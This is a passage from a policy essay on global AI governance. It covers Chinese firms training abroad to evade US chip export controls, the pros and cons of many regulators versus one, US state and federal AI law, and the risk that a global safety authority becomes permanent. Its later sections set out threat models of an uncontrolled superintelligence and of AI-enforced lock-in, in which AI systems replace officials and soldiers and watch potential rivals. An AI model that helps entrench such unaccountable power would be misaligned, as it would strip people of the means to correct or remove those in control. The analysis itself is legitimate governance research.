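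A trained model is much easier to move. One with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights) takes up a terabyte or two and fits on a single hard drive. A developer could stop at the legal limit, carry the model abroad and continue training there. The US Commerce Department's November rule on remote access also removed an export control on model weights, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The Biden administration had written that control but never enforced it.

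Money crosses borders easily. Bank deposits, for example, move from one tax haven to another. But most investors who can supply billions live in countries that might join a ban and could enforce it against them. Customers hardly move, so a company that makes its money in the United States, Europe or China needs permission to sell there wherever it trains its models. Governments that fund their own projects, however, do not need customers, and neither do developers who give their models away.

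### Chinese developers in Southeast Asia

The best-documented relocation so far happened because of American export controls. Since October 2022 the US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. In 2023 it extended the restriction to chips for Chinese-headquartered companies in other countries, but the text did not mention renting. American officials had earlier advised that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that demand then fell in China and rose in its neighbours, until Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of AI chips.

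Mint's *Chinese AI firms use foreign data centres for chips*, a Wall Street Journal story from June 2025, describes how one Chinese company used chips abroad. In March 2025 four of its engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 80 terabytes of training data in their suitcases, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. The company had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips at a data centre there, and planned to train a model on them and take it home. The engineers had spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and the program, because both would be hard to change after they left. The company had used the same data centre in July 2024 through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Nvidia and its sellers began to check their customers more strictly, the data centre asked the company to work through a Malaysian entity instead, which both thought might attract less attention.

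If each server held the usual eight H100-class chips, the 2,400 chips could have finished a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about ten days.

Renting computing capacity abroad has since become a large part of China's AI industry. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that rented access to overseas data centres would supply about 24% of China's computing capacity by the end of the year and 31% by the end of 2027, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. About three-quarters of that rented capacity is in Southeast Asia. The host countries gained investment. Sixteen of Malaysia's 27 new data centres are in the state of Johor, and Megaspeed, a Singapore-based operator with sites in Malaysia, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years, as The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026)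 reports. American investigators suspect Megaspeed of smuggling chips to China, which it denies.

Washington's legal response took effect on 19 November 2026, four years after the first restrictions. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that rents significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Data centres already doing this have 90 days to obtain a licence. Suppliers also need a licence to send any advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is American. Washington may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions.

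"Significant" means more than 12 million units of processing performance, about as much as 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work between them. But a customer just below the limit could finish a 10²⁴ FLOP run in about a month, so the limit is far too loose to enforce the draft treaty.

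Companies reacted before any court case. Chinese companies hurried to reserve overseas capacity before the rule arrived. Afterwards, Nvidia had server makers hold back deliveries to the four Southeast Asian countries on the licence list, according to Leon's *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU*, which draws on the Financial Times and CNBC. Chip sellers warned cloud companies that they could not buy if any of the capacity went to Chinese clients. The rental price of one leading Nvidia chip fell by about 7% in a month as operators looked for other customers.

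Developers could still look for other ways around the restrictions. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warned in May that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese firms to rent from data centres inside the United States. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would cover both, has passed the House of Representatives but is not yet law.

The case is good evidence that developers can easily move training abroad when they can rent the chips there, but weaker evidence that they would defy their own government. The Chinese firms were avoiding a foreign government's controls, and their own government had no reason to stop them. If Beijing had banned the training for safety reasons, it could have punished the company and arrested the four engineers when they came home.

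### Firms that threatened to leave, and countries that invited them

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company would try to comply with the EU's AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Within days he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The company announced an office in Dublin that September, and in 2025 it signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Meta refused to sign the code but stayed in Europe. Meta and Apple held back AI products there, citing legal uncertainty, and both began to release them in 2025.

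These firms changed their launch dates but not their training locations, and most of their training was already in the United States. Moving it would not have helped, because the AI Act covers models sold in the EU wherever the developer trains them. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) notes that some readers see the provisions on the Act's reach as an attempt to stop developers from escaping it by relocating. The European cases suggest that threats to leave a rich market are mostly bargaining, but they are weak evidence of how firms would respond to a ban on training.

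Several governments have tried to attract AI companies. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has offered light regulation since 2024, and his government offers large investment projects tax breaks and thirty years of stable rules. In October 2025 OpenAI and Sur Energy, a local company, signed a letter of intent for a data centre of up to 500 megawatts that could cost $25 billion. That would be enough power for four training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once, but the letter doesn't commit either company to build anything.

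The Gulf states have come closer to building at this scale, and their main attractions are cheap energy, capital and speed rather than lax rules. In May 2025 the UAE and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI among the first users. Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would let foreign states keep data centres on Saudi territory under their own law, so those centres would offer little escape from foreign rules. The Gulf also depends on American chips, which lets Washington limit how permissive Gulf governments can be. According to Holland & Knight, the November rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to the UAE unless the transaction involves only certain preapproved entities.

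The most important permissive host may be the United States. Lancieri and colleagues read the January 2025 executive order, which cancelled several safety measures, as a possible invitation for companies to move there. If the EU banned a kind of training, developers would not need to look for a small country with lax laws, because the United States has the world's largest stock of AI chips and a president who opposes worldwide limits.

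Reproductive medicine provides a comparison. Since the end of 2015 Congress has barred the US drug regulator from considering trials that would make heritable changes to human embryos. In 2016 New Scientist reported that John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, had gone to Mexico to transfer an embryo containing a second woman's mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. He said he chose Mexico because it had no rules on the procedure. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive, an American start-up that works on embryo editing, had looked at countries that might permit it, including the UAE. A fertility project needs a laboratory, a few specialists and patients willing to travel, so its needs are much closer to those of a small training run than to those of a 110-megawatt one.

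### How much time one country's halt would buy

Scher and colleagues think that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they expect the next developer would catch up, "likely in a couple of years".

Test results give a similar figure for the American lead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. Abiri's 2% is older and measures a gap in scores, which can't be converted directly into months. The gap may have narrowed since Epoch's calculation. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, citing Nikkei Asia, reports that many saw Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot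 launched in July 2026, as a major step towards catching up with the leading American models. Six months is still a reasonable central estimate, though the true figure could be three months or a year.

But that is only the time China would need to reach the point where the Americans stopped, and superintelligence may be much further on. Let L be the lead, A the time American developers would have needed to get from that point to superintelligence, and B the time the Chinese developers would need. Without a halt, superintelligence arrives after A. With one, it arrives after L + B. The halt therefore delays it by

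L + B − A.

If both countries progress equally fast, the delay is the six-month lead. If the Americans would have needed two years and the Chinese progress half as fast, the delay is two and a half years.

There are reasons to think Chinese developers would be slower. They can learn from American research and products while the Americans are ahead, and a halt would end much of that. They also have less hardware. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao 2025) cites Epoch estimates that gave the United States about 70% of the world's AI computing power and China about 15%. Some of China's best models may also depend on American chips. According to Business Standard, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, has claimed that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other companies trained their latest models on Nvidia chips that the US bars them from buying. If he is right, the November rule could widen the American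 lead.

Emigration would instead reduce both L and B, because American engineers who moved to China or the Gulf after a halt would take their methods with them. Nobody knows how many would move.

Even the longer estimates are short compared with the time diplomacy takes. Guterres has given UN member states a year to develop a framework that would fall short of a treaty. One country's halt might give negotiators time to start, but probably not to finish. A government that expects its rival to keep going also has less reason to halt.

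### Which projects would move

Training runs of around 10²⁴ FLOP would move abroad most easily, because they need fewer than a thousand chips, a few engineers and about a month. Developers who release their models for free have the strongest reason to go, because they have no sales at home to lose. A government that wants a system its neighbours forbid could also easily host a run of this size.

The largest commercial projects would mostly stay. Their sites are too large to move, their revenue comes from countries that could exclude them, and few places have 100 megawatts and 77,000 chips to spare. I would make an exception for a company that already has a large data centre abroad, since it can move a training run there without building anything. The United States and China could also attract projects of any size from elsewhere. So if a worldwide ban on frontier training began today, those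 two countries would matter far more than any small haven.

This becomes less true every year as training costs fall. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a run that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need 10²⁴ in about four and a half years, and the chips for it would cost $24 million instead of $2.4 billion, even if chip prices never fell. The study's range for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, so this could take anywhere from under three years to nearly eight. A worldwide halt would probably slow these improvements, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. To slow them further, Scher and colleagues would also restrict the research itself.

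Lower costs also increase the number of countries that could host a dangerous project. This number is N in the formula for the chance that at least one government permits a fatal project. If each government independently has an illustrative 2% chance of permitting one in a given year, the yearly risk is about 6% with three possible hosts and about 45% with thirty.

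## What many independent regulators catch that one would miss

When more governments can host AI projects, it is more likely that one of them will approve a fatal project, but also that one will notice a mistake the others are making. Regulators can err by approving something harmful or refusing something good, and which error is more common depends partly on who has the power to approve.

### Who approves, and which mistake follows

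*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two ways of choosing projects when everybody makes mistakes. In a polyarchy, any one of several decision-makers can approve a project, so an idea that one firm refuses can go to another. In a hierarchy, every level has to approve a project, so one refusal ends it. Sah and Stiglitz had market economies and bureaucracies in mind.

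Suppose two decision-makers each independently approve a given project with probability p. A polyarchy, where one approval is enough, approves it with probability p(2 − p). A hierarchy, where both must approve, does so with probability p². The difference, 2p(1 − p), is positive unless p is 0 or 1, so a hierarchy stops more bad projects but also rejects more good ones.

The table extends this to three regulators who judge independently. Each is wrong 30% of the time, whether the project is good or bad.

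| Who decides | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved |
|---|---|---|
| One regulator | 70% | 30% |
| Three, any of which can approve | 97% | 66% |
| Three, all of which must approve | 34% | 3% |

Suppose a regulator makes the wrong decision 30% of the time. If it decides for the whole world, the whole world gets it wrong that often. With three independent regulators, all three are wrong only 2.7% of the time (0.3³), so at least one is right about 97% of the time. Each country still makes as many mistakes on average, but people in a country that got it wrong can usually see a better result in another.

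Copying removes most of this gain. If two regulators always follow the third, all three are wrong 30% of the time. If they follow it in half the cases and judge for themselves in the other half, all three are wrong about 16% of the time, six times as often as when they are independent. Regulators often have good reasons to copy, since a small country can't afford to test every drug itself, but each one that copies removes an independent check.

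In 66% of cases, at least one of the same three regulators will be wrong. A mistaken drug approval mostly harms the country that made it. But for a weakest-link risk such as an escaped superintelligence, a single mistaken approval can be disastrous for every country, so adding two independent regulators raises the chance of a disastrous approval from 30% to 66%. Requiring all three to approve would cut the chance to 3%, but it would also block two-thirds of the good projects.

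Sah and Stiglitz give a rule for choosing between the two systems. They differ only over projects on which the reviewers disagree, which a polyarchy approves and a hierarchy refuses. A polyarchy therefore does better if the disputed projects are worth having on average, which means that

αz₁p₁(1 − p₁) > (1 − α)z₂p₂(1 − p₂).

Here α is the share of projects that are good, z₁ the gain from a good one, z₂ the loss from a bad one, and p₁ and p₂ the chances that a single reviewer approves a good and a bad one. If reviewers are wrong 30% of the time, p₁(1 − p₁) and p₂(1 − p₂) are both 0.21 and cancel out. If 99 projects in 100 are good, requiring both reviewers to approve is worthwhile only when the loss from a bad project is more than 99 times the gain from a good one. Hardly any consumer product comes close to that ratio of loss to gain, but an uncontrolled superintelligence could exceed it many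 times over.

In a more realistic version of the model, a firm in a polyarchy takes into account that other firms have already rejected some of the projects it sees, so it should be stricter than an office whose decisions somebody else will check. But it can't tell which projects were rejected unless the other firms label them. AI regulators have the same problem. If a developer asks to train a system in Malaysia after Japan has refused, the Malaysian regulator should know that, and a shared register of refusals would be an inexpensive way to inform it.

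### Thalidomide, COVID-19 and bank capital

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling the sedative thalidomide in 1957. Firms soon sold it in more than 40 countries, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. In September 1960 the American company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell it in the United States, where the law let a company start selling a drug after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer reviewing the application, objected repeatedly because she found the safety data inadequate. She also read a British doctor's report of nerve damage in patients and asked the company to explain it.

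In November 1961 Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, linked thalidomide to a wave of babies born with missing or shortened limbs, and Grünenthal withdrew the drug that month. It harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. The FDA counted 17 in the United States, where Richardson-Merrell had given trial tablets to more than 1,000 doctors.

Frances Kelsey, who reviewed thalidomide for the FDA, did not foresee the birth defects. Americans were protected partly because the drug was already on sale in Britain, where patients had developed nerve damage. If the FDA had been the world's only regulator, almost all of the children would have escaped harm, but if the whole world had followed West Germany, which had no national system for approving drugs, there would have been many more victims. Nobody in 1960 could have known which of the two to put in charge.

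The World Health Organization (WHO) made a different kind of mistake early in the COVID-19 pandemic. On 28 March 2020 it tweeted "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne". It believed the virus spread mainly in droplets that soon fall to the ground, so it emphasised washing hands and keeping a metre apart. Japanese scientists had traced clusters of infections and found that many began in badly ventilated rooms. That month Japan's government was already telling people to avoid the "three Cs": closed spaces, crowded places and close contact.

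In July 2020, a group of 239 scientists publicly urged health authorities to recognise airborne spread. The WHO then accepted that it could not rule this out and later promoted a version of the three Cs, but it did not state plainly that the virus was airborne until 2021. By the end of 2021, Japan had recorded about 15 COVID deaths per 100,000 people and the United States about 250. Ventilation advice explains only part of that gap, because Japan also had strict border controls and near-universal mask wearing. The case is therefore better evidence about countries' freedom to disagree than about death rates. Japan did not need permission to depart from the WHO's advice, because the WHO could only advise, but many other governments repeated the WHO's mistake.

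Bank regulation is the strongest but most disputed example of harm from a shared rule. In July 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and bank supervisors, agreed that international banks should hold capital equal to 8% of their assets to absorb losses, with assets thought to be safe counted at less than their full value. A bank needed $8 million of capital for $100 million of ordinary business loans, and $4 million for the same amount of home mortgages. In the early 2000s American regulators, followed by the second Basel accord, set the requirement for $100 million of top-rated mortgage securities at $1.6 million. This gave banks across the world the same reason to buy these securities before American house prices fell, and a loss of 1.6% was enough to use up the capital required for them.

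Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, said in a 2015 lecture that convergence on the Basel banking accords may have helped fuel the financial crisis, according to Global Network for Advanced Management's *Is Making Banks Follow the Same Rules a Bad Idea?* (2015). In her article *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions*, she argues that harmonised rules rewarded banks everywhere for following broadly similar strategies, so the regulators' error became global. She would let countries depart from the Basel rules and experiment, while other regulators reviewed the results.

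It is hard to say how much of the crisis this explains. *Faulty Basel* (Levinson 2010) makes the weaker claim that international agreements did little to prevent the meltdown, which could be true even if they didn't contribute to it. Some of the worst losses were at firms outside ordinary bank rules, such as the insurer AIG. Canada had adopted Basel too, but it also capped its banks' total borrowing, and none of its large banks failed. That suggests letting countries add stricter rules to a common minimum.

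Goodhart and Wagner (2012), in *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*, complain that the third Basel accord still doesn't address how alike the largest banks have become. Even a minimum standard can make firms more alike, because they all learn to do well on the same measure. If a worldwide AI rule limited only training compute, developers everywhere would have a reason to improve their systems by methods that use little of it.

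### American states and a federal AI law

American politicians are now having the same argument about AI. California's frontier AI law has applied since January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has enacted a third. California gives developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. In a year or two, officials may be able to see whether the shorter deadline leads to useful warnings or rushed reports.

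States can also enforce the law when nobody else does. On 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026), California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. He alleges that the company broke a general law against unfair or fraudulent business practices by using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. California had a strong reason not to sue, since it attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. A court has yet to decide whether the attorney general is right.

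Federal politicians have tried several times to replace state rules with one national rule. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge such laws in court (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). A House draft in June 2026 would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years (Axios, *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI*, 2026). The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft's wording could cover the three state laws on frontier developers.

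The FRONTIER Act followed in July. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote it for developers who train models using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It would stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revision under which federal law would override weaker state laws and leave stricter ones in force. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

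As of early December 2026, the state laws stand and no federal statute overrides them. Unless the FRONTIER Act passes before the new Congress convenes in January, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both houses, but Trump can veto their bills. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that neither a Utah legislator nor a privacy advocate at a Washington debate on 1 December expected a comprehensive law within a year.

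The central government can reduce diversity among regulators even without a statute. Utah's Doug Fiefia, the legislator at that debate, proposed a bill this year requiring safety plans and incident reports. It cleared a House committee without dissent, but the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter and it died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version dropped important testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

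Industry's case for one rule is about cost. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, points to rules that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they need to do it. His group also estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. That estimate is a weaker argument than the contradictory rules, because nearly all of the savings are tax revenue that the group, using its own assumptions, expects from faster AI adoption.

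Fiefia would let states handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, and leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. That is close to the worldwide floor, but within one country. Trahan's revision is also a floor, but somebody will have to decide which state laws count as stricter. A 72-hour deadline is plainly stricter than a 15-day one, but it is harder to compare a law that requires audits with one that lets injured people sue.

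A single rule can also leave only one person able to act. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the July version let one cabinet secretary issue emergency orders and made those orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe. If that secretary misjudged the danger, no other federal body could correct the mistake on those grounds.

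The states are less independent than they look, because California's law, Utah's failed bill and the FRONTIER Act all set their threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. If a dangerous system needs less than that, all three would miss it. The legislators who wrote the state laws also doubt such laws are enough. In September the sponsors from New York, Illinois and California called coordinated efforts to slow frontier development "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe" (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They asked the companies to agree on a pace that outsiders could verify.

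### The gains and losses of one institution for AI

In *Should artificial intelligence governance be centralised?*, Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp looked at what trade, climate and other treaties suggest about a single AI institution. The table lists their considerations, with an example of each.

| Consideration | Favours | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | One body | Environmental negotiators avoid trade measures for fear of breaking World Trade Organization (WTO) rules |
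| Cost of taking part | One body | Poorer states struggle to follow hundreds of environmental agreements |
| Speed | Several bodies | Tariff talks took 8 months among 19 countries in 1947, and 91 months among 125 countries from 1986 |
| Brittleness | Several bodies | Lobbyists need to capture only one institution |
| Wide membership against strict rules | Several bodies | Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join |
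| Choosing a friendlier forum | Depends | Campaigners left stalled talks and won a landmine ban, but rich states also moved patent disputes to forums that suited them |
| Coordination | Depends | The ozone treaty encouraged the use of gases that worsen global warming |

They worry most about locking in a bad design, which they call "a fate worse than fragmentation". An institution that fails openly can at least be replaced, although its failure may discredit better proposals. An ineffective one that survives can block alternatives for decades, because governments believe somebody is already dealing with the problem. Several institutions would fail in this way only if they all broke down at once.

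An AI treaty could easily go wrong if its founders wrote a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP into the charter and required unanimity to change it. As training became more efficient, developers could build equally dangerous systems with far less computing power, without crossing the limit that inspectors enforced. Cihon, Maas and Kemp think good design can reduce this danger, for instance through periodic renegotiation. Their evidence is a set of historical examples rather than a statistical test, and in most of those cases the world could tolerate a slow or failed institution.

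Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, gives a more general reason to fear concentrated authority. He compares rulers with investment managers. If 100 equally able managers each invest a hundredth of a country's wealth independently, the average return is the same as with one manager, but the year-to-year variation is a tenth as large. A centralised state may get a ruler like Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew or one like Uganda's Idi Amin. Sah adds that a bad ruler can damage a country so badly that it cannot easily recover, even under a good successor. He thinks this fits the record of developing countries since the Second World War, where most centralised governments did badly and a few did very well.

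### Where diversity stops correcting errors

Diversity among regulators corrects errors only if they judge for themselves and others can see the results. A dictator who bans foreign newspapers can prolong his country's mistakes long after its neighbours have corrected theirs. The world also has to survive the harm and be able to change course, as it did after thalidomide, even though the children's injuries were permanent. Finally, governments must be free to copy better rules, and people must be free to leave places with worse ones.

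Independence and visibility are already weak in AI, but governments can improve both. They can set different thresholds, for example, and require developers to publish incidents that only the developers know about. For some risks, however, no policy can reverse a mistake after it happens. If one country approves an uncontrolled superintelligence, the countries that refused may not survive to learn from it. In these cases, the 66% chance that somebody approves a bad project matters far more than the 97% chance that somebody is right.

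A worldwide rule could keep several independent reviewers and let any one of them stop a training run above the limit, as in the last row of the first table. If the reviewers really were independent, this would cut the chance of a mistaken approval to 3%. They would also refuse safe and useful projects much more often.

People who expect great benefits from AI object that such refusals delay those benefits. About 60 million people die each year. If a safe superintelligence could halve that number, each year of delay would mean 30 million preventable deaths, or about 0.4% of everyone alive. On those assumptions, a year's delay is justified only if it lowers the chance of a disaster that kills everyone by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Someone who puts the total risk at 10% may well think a year of safety research achieves that, but someone who puts it at 0.1% can't, because the total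 risk is smaller than the required reduction. If future generations count too, a much smaller reduction would justify the delay, since extinction would also prevent their lives.

Excessive caution is also hard to detect under a global rule. After thalidomide, Congress tightened American drug law, and new medicines began to reach American patients later than British ones. British doctors were treating high blood pressure with propranolol, a beta-blocker, years before the FDA approved that use in 1976. The pharmacologist William Wardell could document the delay because he had Britain to compare with. Under a worldwide ban on training AI models above some limit, no country could provide that comparison, and people would not know which treatments they had gone without.

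This is a strong reason to keep the worldwide rule narrow and give it an expiry date, so that its supporters have to make the case for it again. It is a weaker reason to have no rule, because a government that finds it has been too cautious can still approve the project later.

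## Estimating the risk that a global authority becomes permanent

Governments can relax an overly cautious worldwide rule only while they still have power over the people who enforce it. The authority's strength alone does not prove that they would lose that power permanently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the usual ways of correcting a bad government would fail.

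### How past tyrannies ended

"The Totalitarian Threat", the economist Bryan Caplan's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), examines the three deadliest dictatorships of the twentieth century. Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and Caplan thinks he would have ruled for life with a less aggressive foreign policy. In the Soviet Union and China, the dictator died and his successors did not want to continue in the same way. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping in effect returned Chinese farming to private hands. Gorbachev's moderate reforms later got out of control, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

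Caplan thinks totalitarian communism ended because senior officials could see that people abroad were richer and happier, and lost faith in it. He rejects the idea that it ended because it didn't work, since Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good. A dictator can close the borders, as North Korea's and Albania's did, but his country then falls behind its neighbours until they can remove him at little risk. A world government would face neither threat, because its officials would have no better country to look at and its economy could stagnate without a rival overtaking it.

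Caplan says less about enforcers changing sides, which can end a dictatorship within days. Romania's army went over to the protesters on 22 December 1989, and Nicolae Ceaușescu fled the capital by helicopter the same day. In August 1991 members of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building for the leaders of the Moscow coup.

This is a small sample, and Caplan counts the collapse of the Soviet bloc as basically one data point. He also notes that ordinary authoritarian governments, which don't try to remake human nature, have lasted much longer than totalitarian ones. A safety authority that went bad would probably be the ordinary kind, so the short lives of the three dictatorships are not very reassuring.

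### What AI could remove

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. It can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory, including taxation. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom wants a good singleton because it could stop arms races, which independent states may be unable to do. But when a state goes bad today, its rivals may overtake or invade it, its people may emigrate, and foreign ideas may reach those who stay, whereas a bad singleton would face none of these checks. He suggests that a good singleton might keep different societies inside it as insurance, and he thinks it more likely than not that a singleton of some kind will form eventually.

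The leaders of a singleton could still die or lose the loyalty of their soldiers. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AI could remove those checks too. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The argument assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. If most of the world's economic and military powers then set up an institution and let it defend itself, the three think it could pursue its founders' aims for at least millions of years. It would work like this:

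1. The founders store their values in AI systems, which can judge situations the founders never imagined. They keep copies in many places, so that no local disaster destroys them all.
2. They replace officials, police and soldiers with AI systems that reliably pursue those values. Human staff want status and safety, and they change their minds.
3. They guard against gradual change by starting a fresh copy of the original system for hard cases, or by letting many copies vote.
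4. They watch everyone else closely enough to stop them building rival weapons or institutions.

Majority voting among copies of an AI system can greatly reduce errors. If each of five copies has an independent 1% chance of judging wrongly, the majority will be wrong about once in 100,000 decisions. But copies of one system probably share its flaws, just as regulators who copy each other share mistakes, so the error rate would be higher. Finnveden and colleagues suggest giving the copies different experiences. They are confident that an institution could preserve a record of its values and defend itself, but they are less sure that its AI systems would stay loyal, and they cannot rule out every source of drift. They claim only that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone is likely to build one.

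Caplan's emphasis on succession looks slightly too strong in light of their paper, which cites Anders Sandberg's finding that the average dictator would keep power only about four years longer if people did not age. Most dictators therefore lose power for other reasons, and the loyalty of enforcers may matter more than the leader's lifespan. AI could make the largest difference here. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) argues that rulers have always depended on their population for production and armies, and that capable AI and robots would end this dependence. He presents this as an unlikely but very bad outcome.

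*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) takes the opposite view, that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long term. Its reasons include that the technology crosses borders, that autonomous agents may act against the regime, and that rulers who justify themselves by economic growth are in danger when growth stops. Borders and growth matter much less to a government with no foreign rivals. The argument about disobedient agents is stronger, because a ruler who cannot control his AI cannot use it to stay in power. But everyone else might be unable to control it too, which is the disaster the worldwide rule is supposed to prevent.

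A ban on AGI helps keep the authority that enforces it from becoming permanent. As long as the ban holds and the authority has not exempted itself, its directors don't have AGI and its inspectors are people, who can resign, leak documents or refuse orders. The ban protects less against repression. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared AI systems under different kinds of government and found that the features that help authoritarianism, such as pooling mass data and relying too heavily on automation, do not need advanced AI.

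### Caplan's estimates, and where a narrow regime falls

Caplan estimated a 5% probability that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. His estimate is 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and 25% if it falls to one. Cheap genetic screening for personality would change his estimate less, lowering it to 3% if parents were free to decide how to use it and raising it to 10% if governments regulated it extensively.

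He calls these figures guesswork. They are consistent only if he gives the world at most a 20% chance of becoming a single country, because at 20%, the 25% risk in that case would account for his entire overall estimate of 5%. Spread evenly over a thousand years, the 25% is about 0.03% a year. He made the estimate in 2008, when AGI seemed remote, and he counted only totalitarian governments, so the risk of any kind of permanent rule should be higher.

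The number of countries means little if one authority can overrule them all whenever it chooses, so a safety treaty does not necessarily belong near the 0.1% just because it leaves that number unchanged. Four powers separate a narrow safety regime from a world government. The last column of the table applies them to the draft agreement on superintelligence by Scher and colleagues.

| Power | Narrow safety regime | World government | Draft agreement |
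|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | A short list of banned activities | Any subject | AI training, chips and some research |
| Force | Members enforce the rules | Its own police or army | Members impose sanctions or disrupt projects |
| Money | Contributions that members can withhold | Its own taxes | Contributions from members of the ruling council |
| Amendment | Members must consent | It can extend its own powers | The ruling council decides for everyone |

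The draft's provisions on force and money come close to those of a narrow regime. It relies on its members' intelligence agencies, and inspectors may make at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country unless the council changes the limit. The director-general can serve at most two four-year terms, and the council can remove them at any time.

It is weaker on amendment. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, which must agree on every new decision. Either can veto decisions by the technical body that runs the system. In an emergency, the director-general can immediately change the training limits, the size of chip cluster that inspectors monitor or the boundaries of forbidden research, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. These rules strongly protect the United States and China, but every other member's obligations can change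 without it having a vote, although the council may invite some of those members to its debates.

### How a narrow regime could grow

The authority might begin by monitoring only large groups of chips. But if training keeps getting more efficient at its recent pace, in less than three years a single chip will do what sixteen do now, and Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous. Their limits on research are meant to prevent this, but enforcing those limits requires checking what researchers do. The draft suggests methods including interviews and workplace monitoring. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, the main AI conferences draw about 70,000 attendees, and the most important chip companies employ about a million people. An authority that began by monitoring chips could therefore end up watching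 many thousands of people, with a sound safety reason for each extension.

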